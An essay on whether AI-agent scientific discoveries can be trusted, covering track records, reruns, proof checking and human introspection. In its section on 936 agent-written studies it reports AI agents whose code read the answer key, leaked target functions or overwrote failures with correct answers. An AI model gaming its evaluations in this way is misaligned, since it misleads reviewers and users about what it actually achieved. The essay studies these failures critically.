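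The main objection is the generality problem, an old one in the theory of knowledge. *Complexly Based Beliefs* illustrates it with Jim, who puts dinner in the oven, sets a timer, and, when the timer goes off, believes the dinner is ready. That exact sequence of events happened once, so only a class of similar events has a success rate. The class could be beliefs based on timers, on this timer, or on timers that Jim set. Each class may have a different rate, and reliabilism by itself doesn't determine which one counts.

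The choice of accuracy figure can decide the verdict on an AI agent's discovery. A defender of a Kosmos discovery can cite the accuracy of all its statements, about 79%, while a critic can cite the 58% for interpretations alone. Neither figure measures how accurate Kosmos's interpretations are in fields where nobody has tested it, and discoveries tend to come from those fields. Models also change every few months, so the figures may describe an earlier model.

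This limits what a track record can support, though it doesn't refute computational reliabilism. It makes sense to use the narrowest class with enough tested cases to give a meaningful rate, and to say which class it is. Saying only that a model is reliable is too vague to justify anything. Suppose instead that about a third of the proteins a model designs for a particular kind of target bind. That rate can justify a laboratory's decision to make thirty of them, but not the belief that any particular one will bind.

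### Running the agents again

A sceptic who wants to know whether Claude could find ART unaided might give the same model the same brief. The new session will almost certainly take a different path, because sampling is random. The software normally draws each word fragment at random, according to probabilities the model has calculated, and every draw affects the ones after it. If an agent has a 5% chance of writing "look at the DNA next to this gene" and a 95% chance of writing "move on", a single draw can determine whether it ever sees the repeats.

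An operator can set the software to take the most probable fragment every time, but this would give up the variety that makes it worth running many sessions. Small rounding differences in the hardware can still change which fragment is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Search results and databases also change over time.

Randomness matters much less when the task has a definite answer. In Alizadeh and colleagues' test, Claude Code scored between 92.6% and 94.5% across three complete runs. Noticing something that nobody asked for is a different kind of task, and an agent may do it only rarely.

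If one session has a probability p of finding an idea, it misses with probability 1 − p. If sessions are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Take p = 0.002, an invented figure, and the 949 sessions of the enzyme search:

1 − 0.998⁹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.85

The full search then has an 85% chance of finding the idea, so even repeating all of it would miss the idea 15% of the time. A sceptic who reruns one session will miss it 99.8% of the time, and would need about 1,500 sessions for a 95% chance of finding it. A single failed rerun is therefore almost no evidence that the original transcript was staged or that someone secretly gave the agent a hint.

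The calculation wrongly assumes that sessions are independent. They share a model and a brief, and in the enzyme search the agents opened new tasks in response to earlier ones. Suppose that only one in ten possible wordings of the brief would lead agents to look beside the gene, and that each session has a 2% chance of success with those wordings and no chance with the rest. Averaged over wordings, the chance per session is still 0.2%. But all 949 sessions get the same wording, so the search almost certainly succeeds with one wording in ten and always fails with the others. Its overall chance of success drops from 85% to about 10%.

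*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) gives some reason to expect this sort of overlap. Evans asked thousands of scientists to rate ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models that answer without an extended reasoning stage kept producing similar ideas. Reasoning models produced a wider range, but none of the models spontaneously proposed that an effect might not exist. If no session will ever propose a certain kind of idea, running more sessions won't produce one.

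A fair rerun would repeat the session, vary the wording of the brief, and report how often the idea turned up. Varying the wording would also show whether the finding depended on something the experts had put in the brief. The rerun would have to keep the agents away from anything published about ART since the original session, or they could look up the answer.

Rerunning the code also requires the model. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports on an audit of papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference. Four of the papers relied on models that have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments. The same will happen to agent-made discoveries unless companies keep old models available. Other people can still test the findings in other ways, but the original transcripts will be the only evidence of what the model could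 do.

### 936 studies by agents

The largest trial of agents repeating and checking one another's work ended in November 2026. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues describe it in the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, and Maier (2026) gives a detailed account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace, and wrote 936 studies with code and data. People chose the topics and supplied the hardware and budgets, but had to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. Most experiments involved training or probing small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

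In their audits, the agents recomputed headline results from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. But the files can agree with the paper even when the experiment is worthless. The agents had founded a journal, and its editor, also an agent, read the code of three submissions that would all have passed a rerun. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

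The editor's warning led another agent to audit its own submission, where it found leaked answers. Without them, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent withdrew the paper.

Referees that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. Running code could separate good objections from bad ones. When a guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

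Interpretation went wrong most often, as it had with Kosmos. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. At one point agents sent too many requests, received thousands of error messages, and plotted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement, in a graph that anyone with the files could have reproduced exactly.

The agents also produced few new ideas. The researchers used two Gemini models to compare 202 of the agents' studies with similar human preprints. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored about two points higher for rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. Both scores are weak evidence because the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results, and because the judges read only text, a method that had performed badly elsewhere in the same experiment.

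Comparing what the studies contained is more informative. The researchers compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers accepted at major conferences, all on continual learning (how a model can learn new things without losing old ones). Among the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, phenomenon or benchmark, while 20% of the agent studies did. A fix that beat the best existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies.

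The human papers had already passed reviewers who look for novelty, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between agents and ordinary researchers. That selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Most of the agents' studies went no further than diagnosing a problem in a test setup the agents had built themselves. Where people and agents had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

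## Does the origin of a hypothesis matter to whether it is true?

A biologist can count the ART repeats or infect a fresh culture without knowing how the agent came to notice a pattern. This suggests a simple argument that opaque idea generation does no harm to a finding:

1. How well evidence supports a hypothesis depends on the hypothesis and the evidence, and not on who or what proposed it.
2. The tests that produced the evidence are open, so other people can inspect and repeat them.
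3. Therefore a finding that passes such tests is no weaker because nobody can inspect its source.

The argument applies the old distinction between discovery and justification to machines. Its conclusion follows if its premises are true, and in some parts of science they clearly are. In other parts, facts about a hypothesis's origin are part of the evidence.

### Black boxes for ideas only

Mizrahi argues in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction* that scientists may use a black-box AI system to generate ideas, but should not use it to test, confirm or justify those ideas until they can explain how it works.

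The rule is partly meant to avoid the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a claim's origin as proof that it is true or false. Mizrahi borrows an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which someone rejects the theory of relativity because Einstein was Jewish. The philosopher Ronald Giere has suggested that Reichenbach had such cases in mind in 1938, and wanted an account of science that left no room for a distinction between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. Accepting a claim because of its origin is also a fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé's dream of a snake biting its tail is no evidence that benzene is a ring, and the fact that a computer produced a hypothesis is no evidence that the hypothesis is true.

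Mizrahi allows that an idea's origin sometimes bears on its truth, and says that scientists should then assess the origin as part of the justification. This is a large concession, because if a model's track record is a reason to believe its output, then the model is part of the context of justification, which the rule forbids.

### Two cases from before AI agents

Eamon Duede, a philosopher of science, defends a similar view with examples in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022). Duede argues that opacity causes trouble mainly when scientists treat a neural network's output as a finding. They can avoid the trouble by using the output to decide which hypotheses to pursue and then justifying those hypotheses by other means.

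His first case comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot with geometric measurements and also with algebraic quantities, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected the two were related but didn't know how, so they trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometry. On knots it hadn't trained on, the network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

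The researchers then measured which inputs had the most effect on the network's accuracy, and three stood out. They combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it related to the signature. They built awkward knots that broke the first version of the conjecture, revised it, and proved the following theorem for every hyperbolic knot K (a large class of knots):

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

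Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, inj measures how narrow that space gets, and c is a fixed constant. The slope is roughly twice the signature, and the theorem limits how far it can be from exactly twice. The proof does not rely on the network.

Duede's second case is about predicting where earthquake aftershocks occur. The best theory had an AUC of 0.583, while a neural network scored 0.85. AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen place that had an aftershock than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three quantities missing from the theory, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions.

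The earthquake case is less clear-cut than the knot theorem. Three quantities track the network's predictions, but this is evidence about earthquakes only if the network is accurate, and then the justification depends partly on an opaque output. Duede avoids this problem by pointing out that the revised theory also fits established physics and predicts aftershocks better than the old one. A study that showed only the match with the network would not have had that support.

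### A counterexample anyone can check

The argument works best in mathematics, where a proof can settle a question without data. In July 2026, an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which calculate a new point from the coordinates of an old one using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point, with a minus sign if it flips the region. If the determinant is never zero, the map doesn't flatten or fold any sufficiently small region. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. This would mean that two different points never land in the same place, however far apart they are.

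Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map in full. It sends the point (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R). With u as shorthand for 1 + xy, the three formulas are:

P = u³z + uy²(3u + 1)

Q = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that no two points can land together. But (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking this takes only school arithmetic. For the second point, xy = −3/2, so u and 3u + 1 both equal −1/2, and:

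P = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

Q = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Computer algebra software can confirm the determinant almost instantly, but one can also do it by hand. Let t = x/u. Going from (x, y, z) to (t, y, P) multiplies volumes by u, and going from there to (P, Q, R) multiplies them by −2/u. The product is −2. The same substitution shows why three points collide, because it turns the three formulas into a cubic equation for t:

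2Pt³ − Qt² + 2t − R = 0

For the target (−1/4, 0, 0), this becomes −t³/2 + 2t = 0, which has the solutions 0, −2 and 2. Each solution corresponds to one of the three starting points.

It is much harder to see how anyone would come up with the map. Tao points out that the determinant of a map like this could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, all of which have to vanish. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be unlikely to succeed. But a reader who has done the arithmetic doesn't need to know how the model found the map. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, but it is false in three or more, and would still be false if someone deleted every record of the session.

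According to *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Akhil Mathew were discussing the conjecture on the night of the World Cup final, and Mathew asked whether one could find a counterexample. Alpöge, who works at Harvard and Anthropic, passed the question to Claude Fable. The next day he announced the result by posting the map on social media, and thanked the model as a good friend who had kept working during the final. Tao is more reserved, and writes that the result was shown "using the Fable AI".

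### What a Lean proof settles

Few results are this easy to check by hand. For example, on 4 December 2026, OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and very few people have the training to follow them.

According to the conjecture, every smooth four-dimensional space that is topologically the same as the ordinary sphere is also smoothly the same as it. Two spaces are topologically the same if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches their points one to one. They are smoothly the same if such a map and its inverse are also smooth, with no sudden changes of slope. A space that is topologically but not smoothly the same as the ordinary sphere is called an exotic sphere, and a single four-dimensional example would disprove the conjecture.

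OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that a public build accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's standard axioms and leaves no steps unproved. This establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists. The proof doesn't cover the papers' other results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres.

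The papers reach the main result by two routes, and the Lean proof follows the one that uses objects called monopoles. The other uses "lasagna modules", which the mathematician Kim Morrison developed with two colleagues. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was thrilled to see them used but noted that this route has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has set up a repository where people and their AIs can help write one.

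Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, so someone has to read it. The auditing site Go Check Yourself began doing so the day after the release. According to its report, *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), the theorem negates a version of the conjecture adapted from Lean's main mathematics library. The auditors also searched 1,931 files, nearly 328,000 lines of code, and found no added axioms or skipped proofs in OpenAI's argument. They didn't need to know anything about the model to do this.

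A reader has less evidence that a proof is correct when the paper comes without Lean code. In October, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, counts 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without formal proofs "could have issues".

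Whether something is a sign error doesn't depend on who made it. But nobody can read the roughly 400 unformalised papers closely right away, and mathematicians have to decide which results to rely on before the checking is finished. Until then, the source matters, and it is reasonable for them to consider how often this author gets things wrong.

Alpöge announced the result and thanked the model by name. OpenAI instead listed itself as the only author of all six papers on four-dimensional spheres, according to 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026), though GeekRadar reports that the company attributes the manuscripts to an internal model that it hasn't named. This difference in credit doesn't affect whether the mathematics is sound.

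### When the model's output is the evidence

The case is different when scientists use a model's output as evidence for another claim. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. A biologist might use a predicted shape to explain why a mutation disables an enzyme, much as they would use a shape measured in the laboratory.

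Mizrahi's rule would forbid this. Yet, as Mizrahi notes, more than two million people have used AlphaFold 2, which has predicted shapes for nearly all of the 200 million proteins researchers have identified. Laboratories will never test most of those predictions. Duede also treats protein folding as an exception to his argument, because the output itself needs justifying. In 2022 he thought that only transparency about the network could justify it.

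Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, disagrees. AlphaFold 3 sometimes invents a neat, compact structure for a disordered region, a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. Nobody can trace these errors to a particular part of the network, and more training won't remove them all. But the system has ways of catching them:

- It generates many candidate structures and ranks them. The ranking uses a part of the network trained to predict errors, along with rules from chemistry, such as a penalty for atoms that overlap.
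- It gives each part of the chosen structure a confidence score, so that users know which parts to be wary of.

The developers tested the scores on proteins that weren't in the training data and found that low scores did pick out disordered regions. A biologist can therefore rely on the high-scoring parts without understanding how the network produced them. Rathkopf concludes that we should assess the whole workflow, including the checks, not just the model.

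Rathkopf also considers a reply like Duede's, that we trust such systems because we can test their predictions afterwards. He answers that discovery and justification are hard to separate in practice. For instance, DeepMind funded AlphaFold partly because its developers had good theoretical reasons, before any large-scale test, to expect accurate predictions.

His other case, a weather forecasting system called SEEDS, suggests an even simpler answer. SEEDS uses a few conventional forecasts to generate new ones, typically 512, and the share that contain a cyclone helps forecasters estimate its probability. Some of the 512 may be physically impossible, but one bad forecast in so many hardly changes the estimate. The developers also compared the probabilities with past weather. A city deciding whether to evacuate needs a justified forecast before it can see whether the cyclone arrives.

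Rathkopf seems right that opaque outputs can be good evidence, which makes Mizrahi's rule too strict. But he adds that researchers must already know a lot about the subject to build the checks. Biologists knew that disordered regions tend to be loose and exposed, so they knew what a suspicious structure would look like. They have no comparable knowledge of what the ART enzyme does. If an agent judged that the enzyme and its neighbouring gene worked together, they would have no tested confidence score to show how far to trust that judgement. Something close to Mizrahi's rule still makes sense for findings at the edge of a field.

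### Prediction and accommodation

Even when the evidence comes from an ordinary experiment, its value can depend on how the hypothesis came about. A hypothesis predicts a result if it was stated without using that result, and accommodates the result if it was built to fit. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether prediction deserves more weight than accommodation. William Whewell thought it did, while John Stuart Mill thought an equally good fit to known facts was worth just as much.

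Suppose ten patients take a drug and some recover. An agent has a rule for who recovers, based on age, diet and so on, and the rule is right about all ten. If recovery is as unpredictable as a coin toss, any single useless rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right about all ten. So if the agent wrote down just one rule before the trial, the rule's success is impressive.

But suppose the agent tried 1,000 unrelated rules on the finished data and reported the one that fitted. Even if all the rules are useless, the chance that at least one fits all ten patients is:

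1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 62%

Both cases could have exactly the same rule and data and differ only in the rule's origin. Mill had a point, because the date on which someone wrote the rule down doesn't matter in itself. The relevant facts are whether the data influenced which rule the agent reported and how many other rules it could have reported.

Language models make it harder to judge whether a hypothesis was fitted to the results it claims to predict, because the fitting can happen during training. If a model's training data included a paper about a trial, an agent using that model might propose a rule that correctly predicts the trial's results without opening the trial data. Its transcript would look like a genuine prediction, but the rule may simply reflect the published results. A person might also remember a paper without realising it, but language models are trained on far more text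 than any person has read.

New experiments avoid the problem of test results appearing in a model's training data. In Anthropic's study of binders, the laboratories made the proteins after the models had designed them, so the training data couldn't have included the measurements. The researchers in Duede's knot case took a related precaution by testing their network on knots it hadn't trained on.

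### A thousand hypotheses

Agents can also generate hypotheses so easily that lucky results become a serious problem. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which only 20 are true, and a laboratory tests them all. The test has 80% power, meaning it detects 80% of true hypotheses, and a false-positive rate of 5%.

Sixteen of the 20 true hypotheses pass, as do 49 of the 980 false ones, so 16 of the 65 successes, or about 25%, are true.

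If the laboratory publishes only the successes, each paper could come with open data, working code and a statistically significant result. A reader could check any of them thoroughly and find nothing wrong, even though three quarters of the conclusions would be false. To see the problem, the reader would have to know about the 935 hypotheses that failed, or at least how often the system's ideas turn out to be true.

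The same calculation can be done with odds. A true hypothesis is 16 times as likely to pass as a false one (80% divided by 5%), so a pass multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 16. Starting from 20 to 980, one pass brings the odds to 320 to 980, which is the same 25%. A second, independent pass multiplies the odds by 16 again and raises the probability to about 84%.

This shows what is right about the first premise. The factor of 16 depends only on the test, so it is the same whether the hypothesis came from an expert, a model or a dream. But the starting odds depend on the source, and they make an enormous difference when there is only one test:

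| True hypotheses per 1,000 proposed | Chance of being true after one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 34% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 84% | 99% |
| 200 | 80% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The source of a hypothesis matters less as it passes more independent tests. After three passes, a hypothesis is probably true even if it came from a terrible source. But the tests have to be independent. If the 49 false hypotheses passed because of a contaminated chemical, they will probably pass again in any laboratory that uses the same batch. Rerunning the original code on the original data would not change the odds.

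Mathematics also avoids this problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the company published statistics on how many problems its model had attempted, along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The statistics help show how good the model is, but they don't affect whether a particular proof is valid, because a valid proof stays valid even if the model failed at a thousand other problems. In a laboratory science, the same statistics would affect how much we should believe each result.

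### Deciding what to test

Most laboratories can test only a few of the ideas that an agent proposes. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments, with a test that detects about 80% of true hypotheses. It will confirm about 16 true hypotheses if 20% of its ideas are true, but fewer than two if 2% are. So scientists have good reason to care about the source of an idea before they have any evidence for it.

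Duede accepts this. He argues that a model's past accuracy justifies pursuing its suggestions, even if it doesn't justify believing them. That seems reasonable, since pursuing a bad idea usually just wastes time and money. If a fault in the data had produced the earthquake network's high score, the geophysicists might have spent months on the wrong quantities, but a revised theory built on them would probably have failed when tested against real aftershocks.

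Later tests are less help with ideas that nobody pursues. An experiment can show that a chosen hypothesis is false, but it can't show that a better one was never considered. The models in Evans's study never suggested unprompted that an effect might be absent. A field that took all its hypotheses from such models could test each one carefully and still get a lopsided view of its subject, with many findings that an effect exists and few that one is absent.

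### What an audit must recover

An auditor who wants to know whether a finding is true can usually ignore the question of what inspired it. But some facts about where it came from do affect how strong the evidence is:

| Fact about origin | When it matters | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| How many hypotheses and analyses the agents tried | When a result could pass by luck | Logs of every attempt, including abandoned ones |
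| What data the model had seen | When existing data serve as the test | Transcripts, and records of the training data |
| Whether the agent chose the test before seeing the results | When the agent designed its own test | A dated plan |
| Whether the evidence includes a model's output | When a study relies on predictions, simulated data or a model's ratings | The methods and code, with tests of that kind of output |
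| How often similar ideas from this source turn out true | When a finding has passed only one or two tests | The source's full record on similar problems |

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture needs none of these, because its proof is self-contained. For the binders, the most important fact is how many designs failed, which Anthropic's success rates show. A drug that an agent picks from old hospital records might need all five.

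An auditor can find most of this in well-kept logs, without understanding the model's computations. The exception is the training data, which companies rarely publish in full and is too large for anyone to read. Searching it for the test data might find an exact copy, but could easily miss a paper that describes the same results in other words. It is usually simpler to collect new data after the model has finished training and the agent has stated its hypothesis.

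## Is human intuition any easier to inspect?

Tests can show that an agent's finding is true without showing where the idea came from, but many people would still hesitate to credit the agent with the discovery. One reason is that nobody can see how it got the idea. The trouble is that this seems to be true of people as well. The parity argument goes like this:

1. Scientists often can't trace where their ideas came from, and neither can anyone else.
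2. We credit them with discoveries anyway.
3. We should hold AI agents to the same standard, unless they differ from scientists in some way that matters.
4. So an untraceable origin can't by itself disqualify an AI from credit.

Mizrahi comes close to this argument when he writes that idea generation may be "unproblematically opaque" in brains and artificial networks alike, though he is discussing how scientists may use AI, not who gets credit. Nobody disputes that we credit scientists. Whether they can trace their ideas is a question for psychology, and most of the disagreement is about whether AI agents differ from scientists in a way that matters for credit.

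### Dreams, buses and a goddess

Whewell attributed the happy thought that begins a discovery to "some fortunate cast of intellect, rising above all rules". The usual example is the chemist Kekulé's vision of a snake. In his own account, translated by Rocke in *It Began with a Daydream*, Kekulé was getting nowhere with his textbook, turned his chair to the fire and fell half asleep. He saw atoms twisting like snakes until one of them seized its own tail. According to Sutton in *Chemistry World*, Kekulé said he spent the rest of the night working out the consequences.

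Kekulé published the ring structure of benzene in 1865, and at an anniversary celebration in 1890 he said the idea had come to him in a dream. According to Linda Hall Library's *August Kekulé*, we don't know whether the story is true. The chemist John Wotiz suspected that Kekulé made up the dream to avoid sharing credit with others who had published similar ideas.

If Kekulé's dream was real, he could trace his idea no further than that. If he invented it, one of the most famous accounts of an idea's origin is false, yet chemists still accepted the ring. But an unverifiable origin can also hide other people's contributions. In Wotiz's version, Kekulé knew where the idea came from and owed others some of the credit.

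The mathematician Henri Poincaré had been working on functions he called Fuchsian when he left for a trip and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto a bus in Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define these functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, quote his remark that nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have prepared the way. Poincaré felt certain at once, but he still checked the result when he got home, and he admitted that such certainty had sometimes misled him.

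Srinivasa Ramanujan said that a goddess, Namagiri, showed him formulas in dreams. In 1913, when he was a clerk in Madras with little formal training, he sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas, mostly without proofs. Hardy was an atheist, but he could judge the formulas without settling where they came from. He and his colleague J. E. Littlewood went through them and found that some were already known and others were new. Hardy couldn't prove some of them but thought they were too strange for anyone to have made up. A few of Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers were wrong.

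These stories are weak evidence of how scientists usually get ideas, because they are about successes and the people involved told them afterwards. Experiments are better evidence because the experimenter knows something about what influenced the person.

### Asking people for their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which people had something fairly close to a scientific insight. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People quickly found easy solutions, such as lengthening one with an extension cord, and each time Maier told them to find another way. Once they had been stuck for several minutes, he wandered past and casually set one cord swinging. They typically then tied a weight to a cord within 45 seconds and swung it like a pendulum,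 so that they could catch it while holding the other.

When Maier asked how they had got the idea, people said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. After a lot of questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and even they may have been guessing. Maier had also tested another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the problem. People who saw the twirling weight before the moving cord all said that the weight had helped and that the moving cord hadn't.

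In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it mattered. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some learned "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Students could remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

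Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their own responses by working out what would plausibly cause them, much as an onlooker would, rather than by remembering their thinking. These explanations are often right when the real cause is obvious, and often wrong when it is something odd like the position of a stocking.

Nisbett and Wilson list several weaknesses in the studies. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might truthfully report comparing the four pairs and finding the last one smoothest, without knowing why it seemed smoothest. That is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help anyone trying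 to find out where an idea came from, because they want to know the cause.

There is also good evidence that people understand some of their choices quite well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size and traffic noise. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one version and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.57 when people chose between films. Other participants saw all of someone's choices and earned money for guessing the weights accurately, but they did clearly worse than the person who had made the choices. This means people weren't just inferring the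 weights from their own behaviour.

The participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they had the nine features in front of them. Someone having an idea has no such list. A chemist may be able to say quite accurately why she preferred one hypothesis to another without knowing why either occurred to her. The parity argument requires only that people can't see where their ideas come from, and Maier's experiment suggests that they often can't.

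### Reasons for choices nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons behind the choice. Three times per person, he used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

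Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%), and no more than 26% even counting those they mentioned later. Their explanations for the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices, and some praised a feature that only the rejected face had. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) compared the words people used in the two kinds of explanation and found very few differences. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect, which the researchers call choice blindness, in a test of jam and tea. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters exchanged cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

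But people may notice more than they mention. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a repeat of the photograph experiment in Singapore, participants immediately reported about 17% of swaps, but three quarters of the participants had reported a problem by the end. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, investigated this with 41 people, using a computer instead of sleight of hand. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time, and including those they picked out afterwards raised the figure to 92%. Remembering a swap later doesn't prove that someone noticed it at the time, but the participants' pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't reported.

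This makes people look less blind to their own choices, but it isn't very reassuring to someone listening to their explanations. Of the ten participants who never spoke up during the experiment, nine thought the swaps were part of it, and eight said they had simply given reasons for the picture in front of them. Whether a person is fooled or just cooperating, the listener hears a plausible reason for a choice the person never made.

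### What scientists leave out

Scientists also know things that they can't put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this tacit knowledge. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an experienced researcher who can tell when a result looks too clean or a curve has the wrong shape, but can't fully explain how. If a hunch depends on this kind of recognition, even an honest and careful scientist can only partly explain where it came from.

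Much of what scientists could say about their thinking never reaches the journals. In a 1963 radio talk, the biologist Peter Medawar asked whether the scientific paper was a fraud. He meant that papers give a false picture of the thinking behind them, not that scientists made up their results. Papers present the observations first and save the interpretation for the end, as if the facts had led an open-minded scientist to the idea. Medawar thought scientists usually started with a hypothesis and used it to decide which observations were worth making.

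On this point, an AI agent may be easier to inspect than a person. The transcript of the enzyme search shows what the agent was reading when it noticed the repeats. Our account of how Kekulé thought of the benzene ring, by contrast, comes from a speech he gave 25 years later.

### Differences that might matter

A critic can accept all of this and still say that a scientist's hunches deserve more trust than a model's. One reason is that colleagues can ask the scientist why she picked a particular gene, what else she tried, and what would change her mind.

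One can put the same questions to a model, and can also ask it a hundred times in separate sessions with one detail changed, which no colleague could do with a scientist. The model's answers may not match its computation, but Maier's experiment suggests that questioning doesn't do much to recover the source of a human idea either. Questioning is better at exposing a bad idea, because the flaws in a weak hypothesis tend to show when its defender has to say what would count against it. Anyone who understands the hypothesis can take part in that discussion, even if they had nothing to do with producing it. The scientist does have the advantage that she will probably remember the project next year, and her colleagues can hold her to what she said.

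People's minds also work in similar ways, which might make their mistakes easier to predict. For example, doctors who expect a drug to work tend to see improvement, so a well-run trial hides from them which patients received it. We are less familiar with how language models go wrong.

But having the same kind of brain as someone is less useful for identifying what influenced them than it sounds. Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that their participants would miss, and most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect. Their predictions were no better than the participants' own reports. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict how accurately people would report the weight they gave each factor when choosing between homes. The average guess was a correlation of 0.44, about half the real figure. We know about human biases mostly from psychology experiments,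 and researchers can run experiments on models much faster. Their findings may not apply to the next model, though, whereas Maier's useless hint would probably still mislead people today.

Scientists also have track records and known training. Hardy had neither to go on when he opened Ramanujan's letter, but he could check many of the formulas himself. When checking takes a lot of time or money, a track record helps people decide whose hunches to pursue. A model can build one quickly by working on thousands of problems with known answers, and testers can count its failures, whereas nobody counted how often Poincaré's hunches were wrong.

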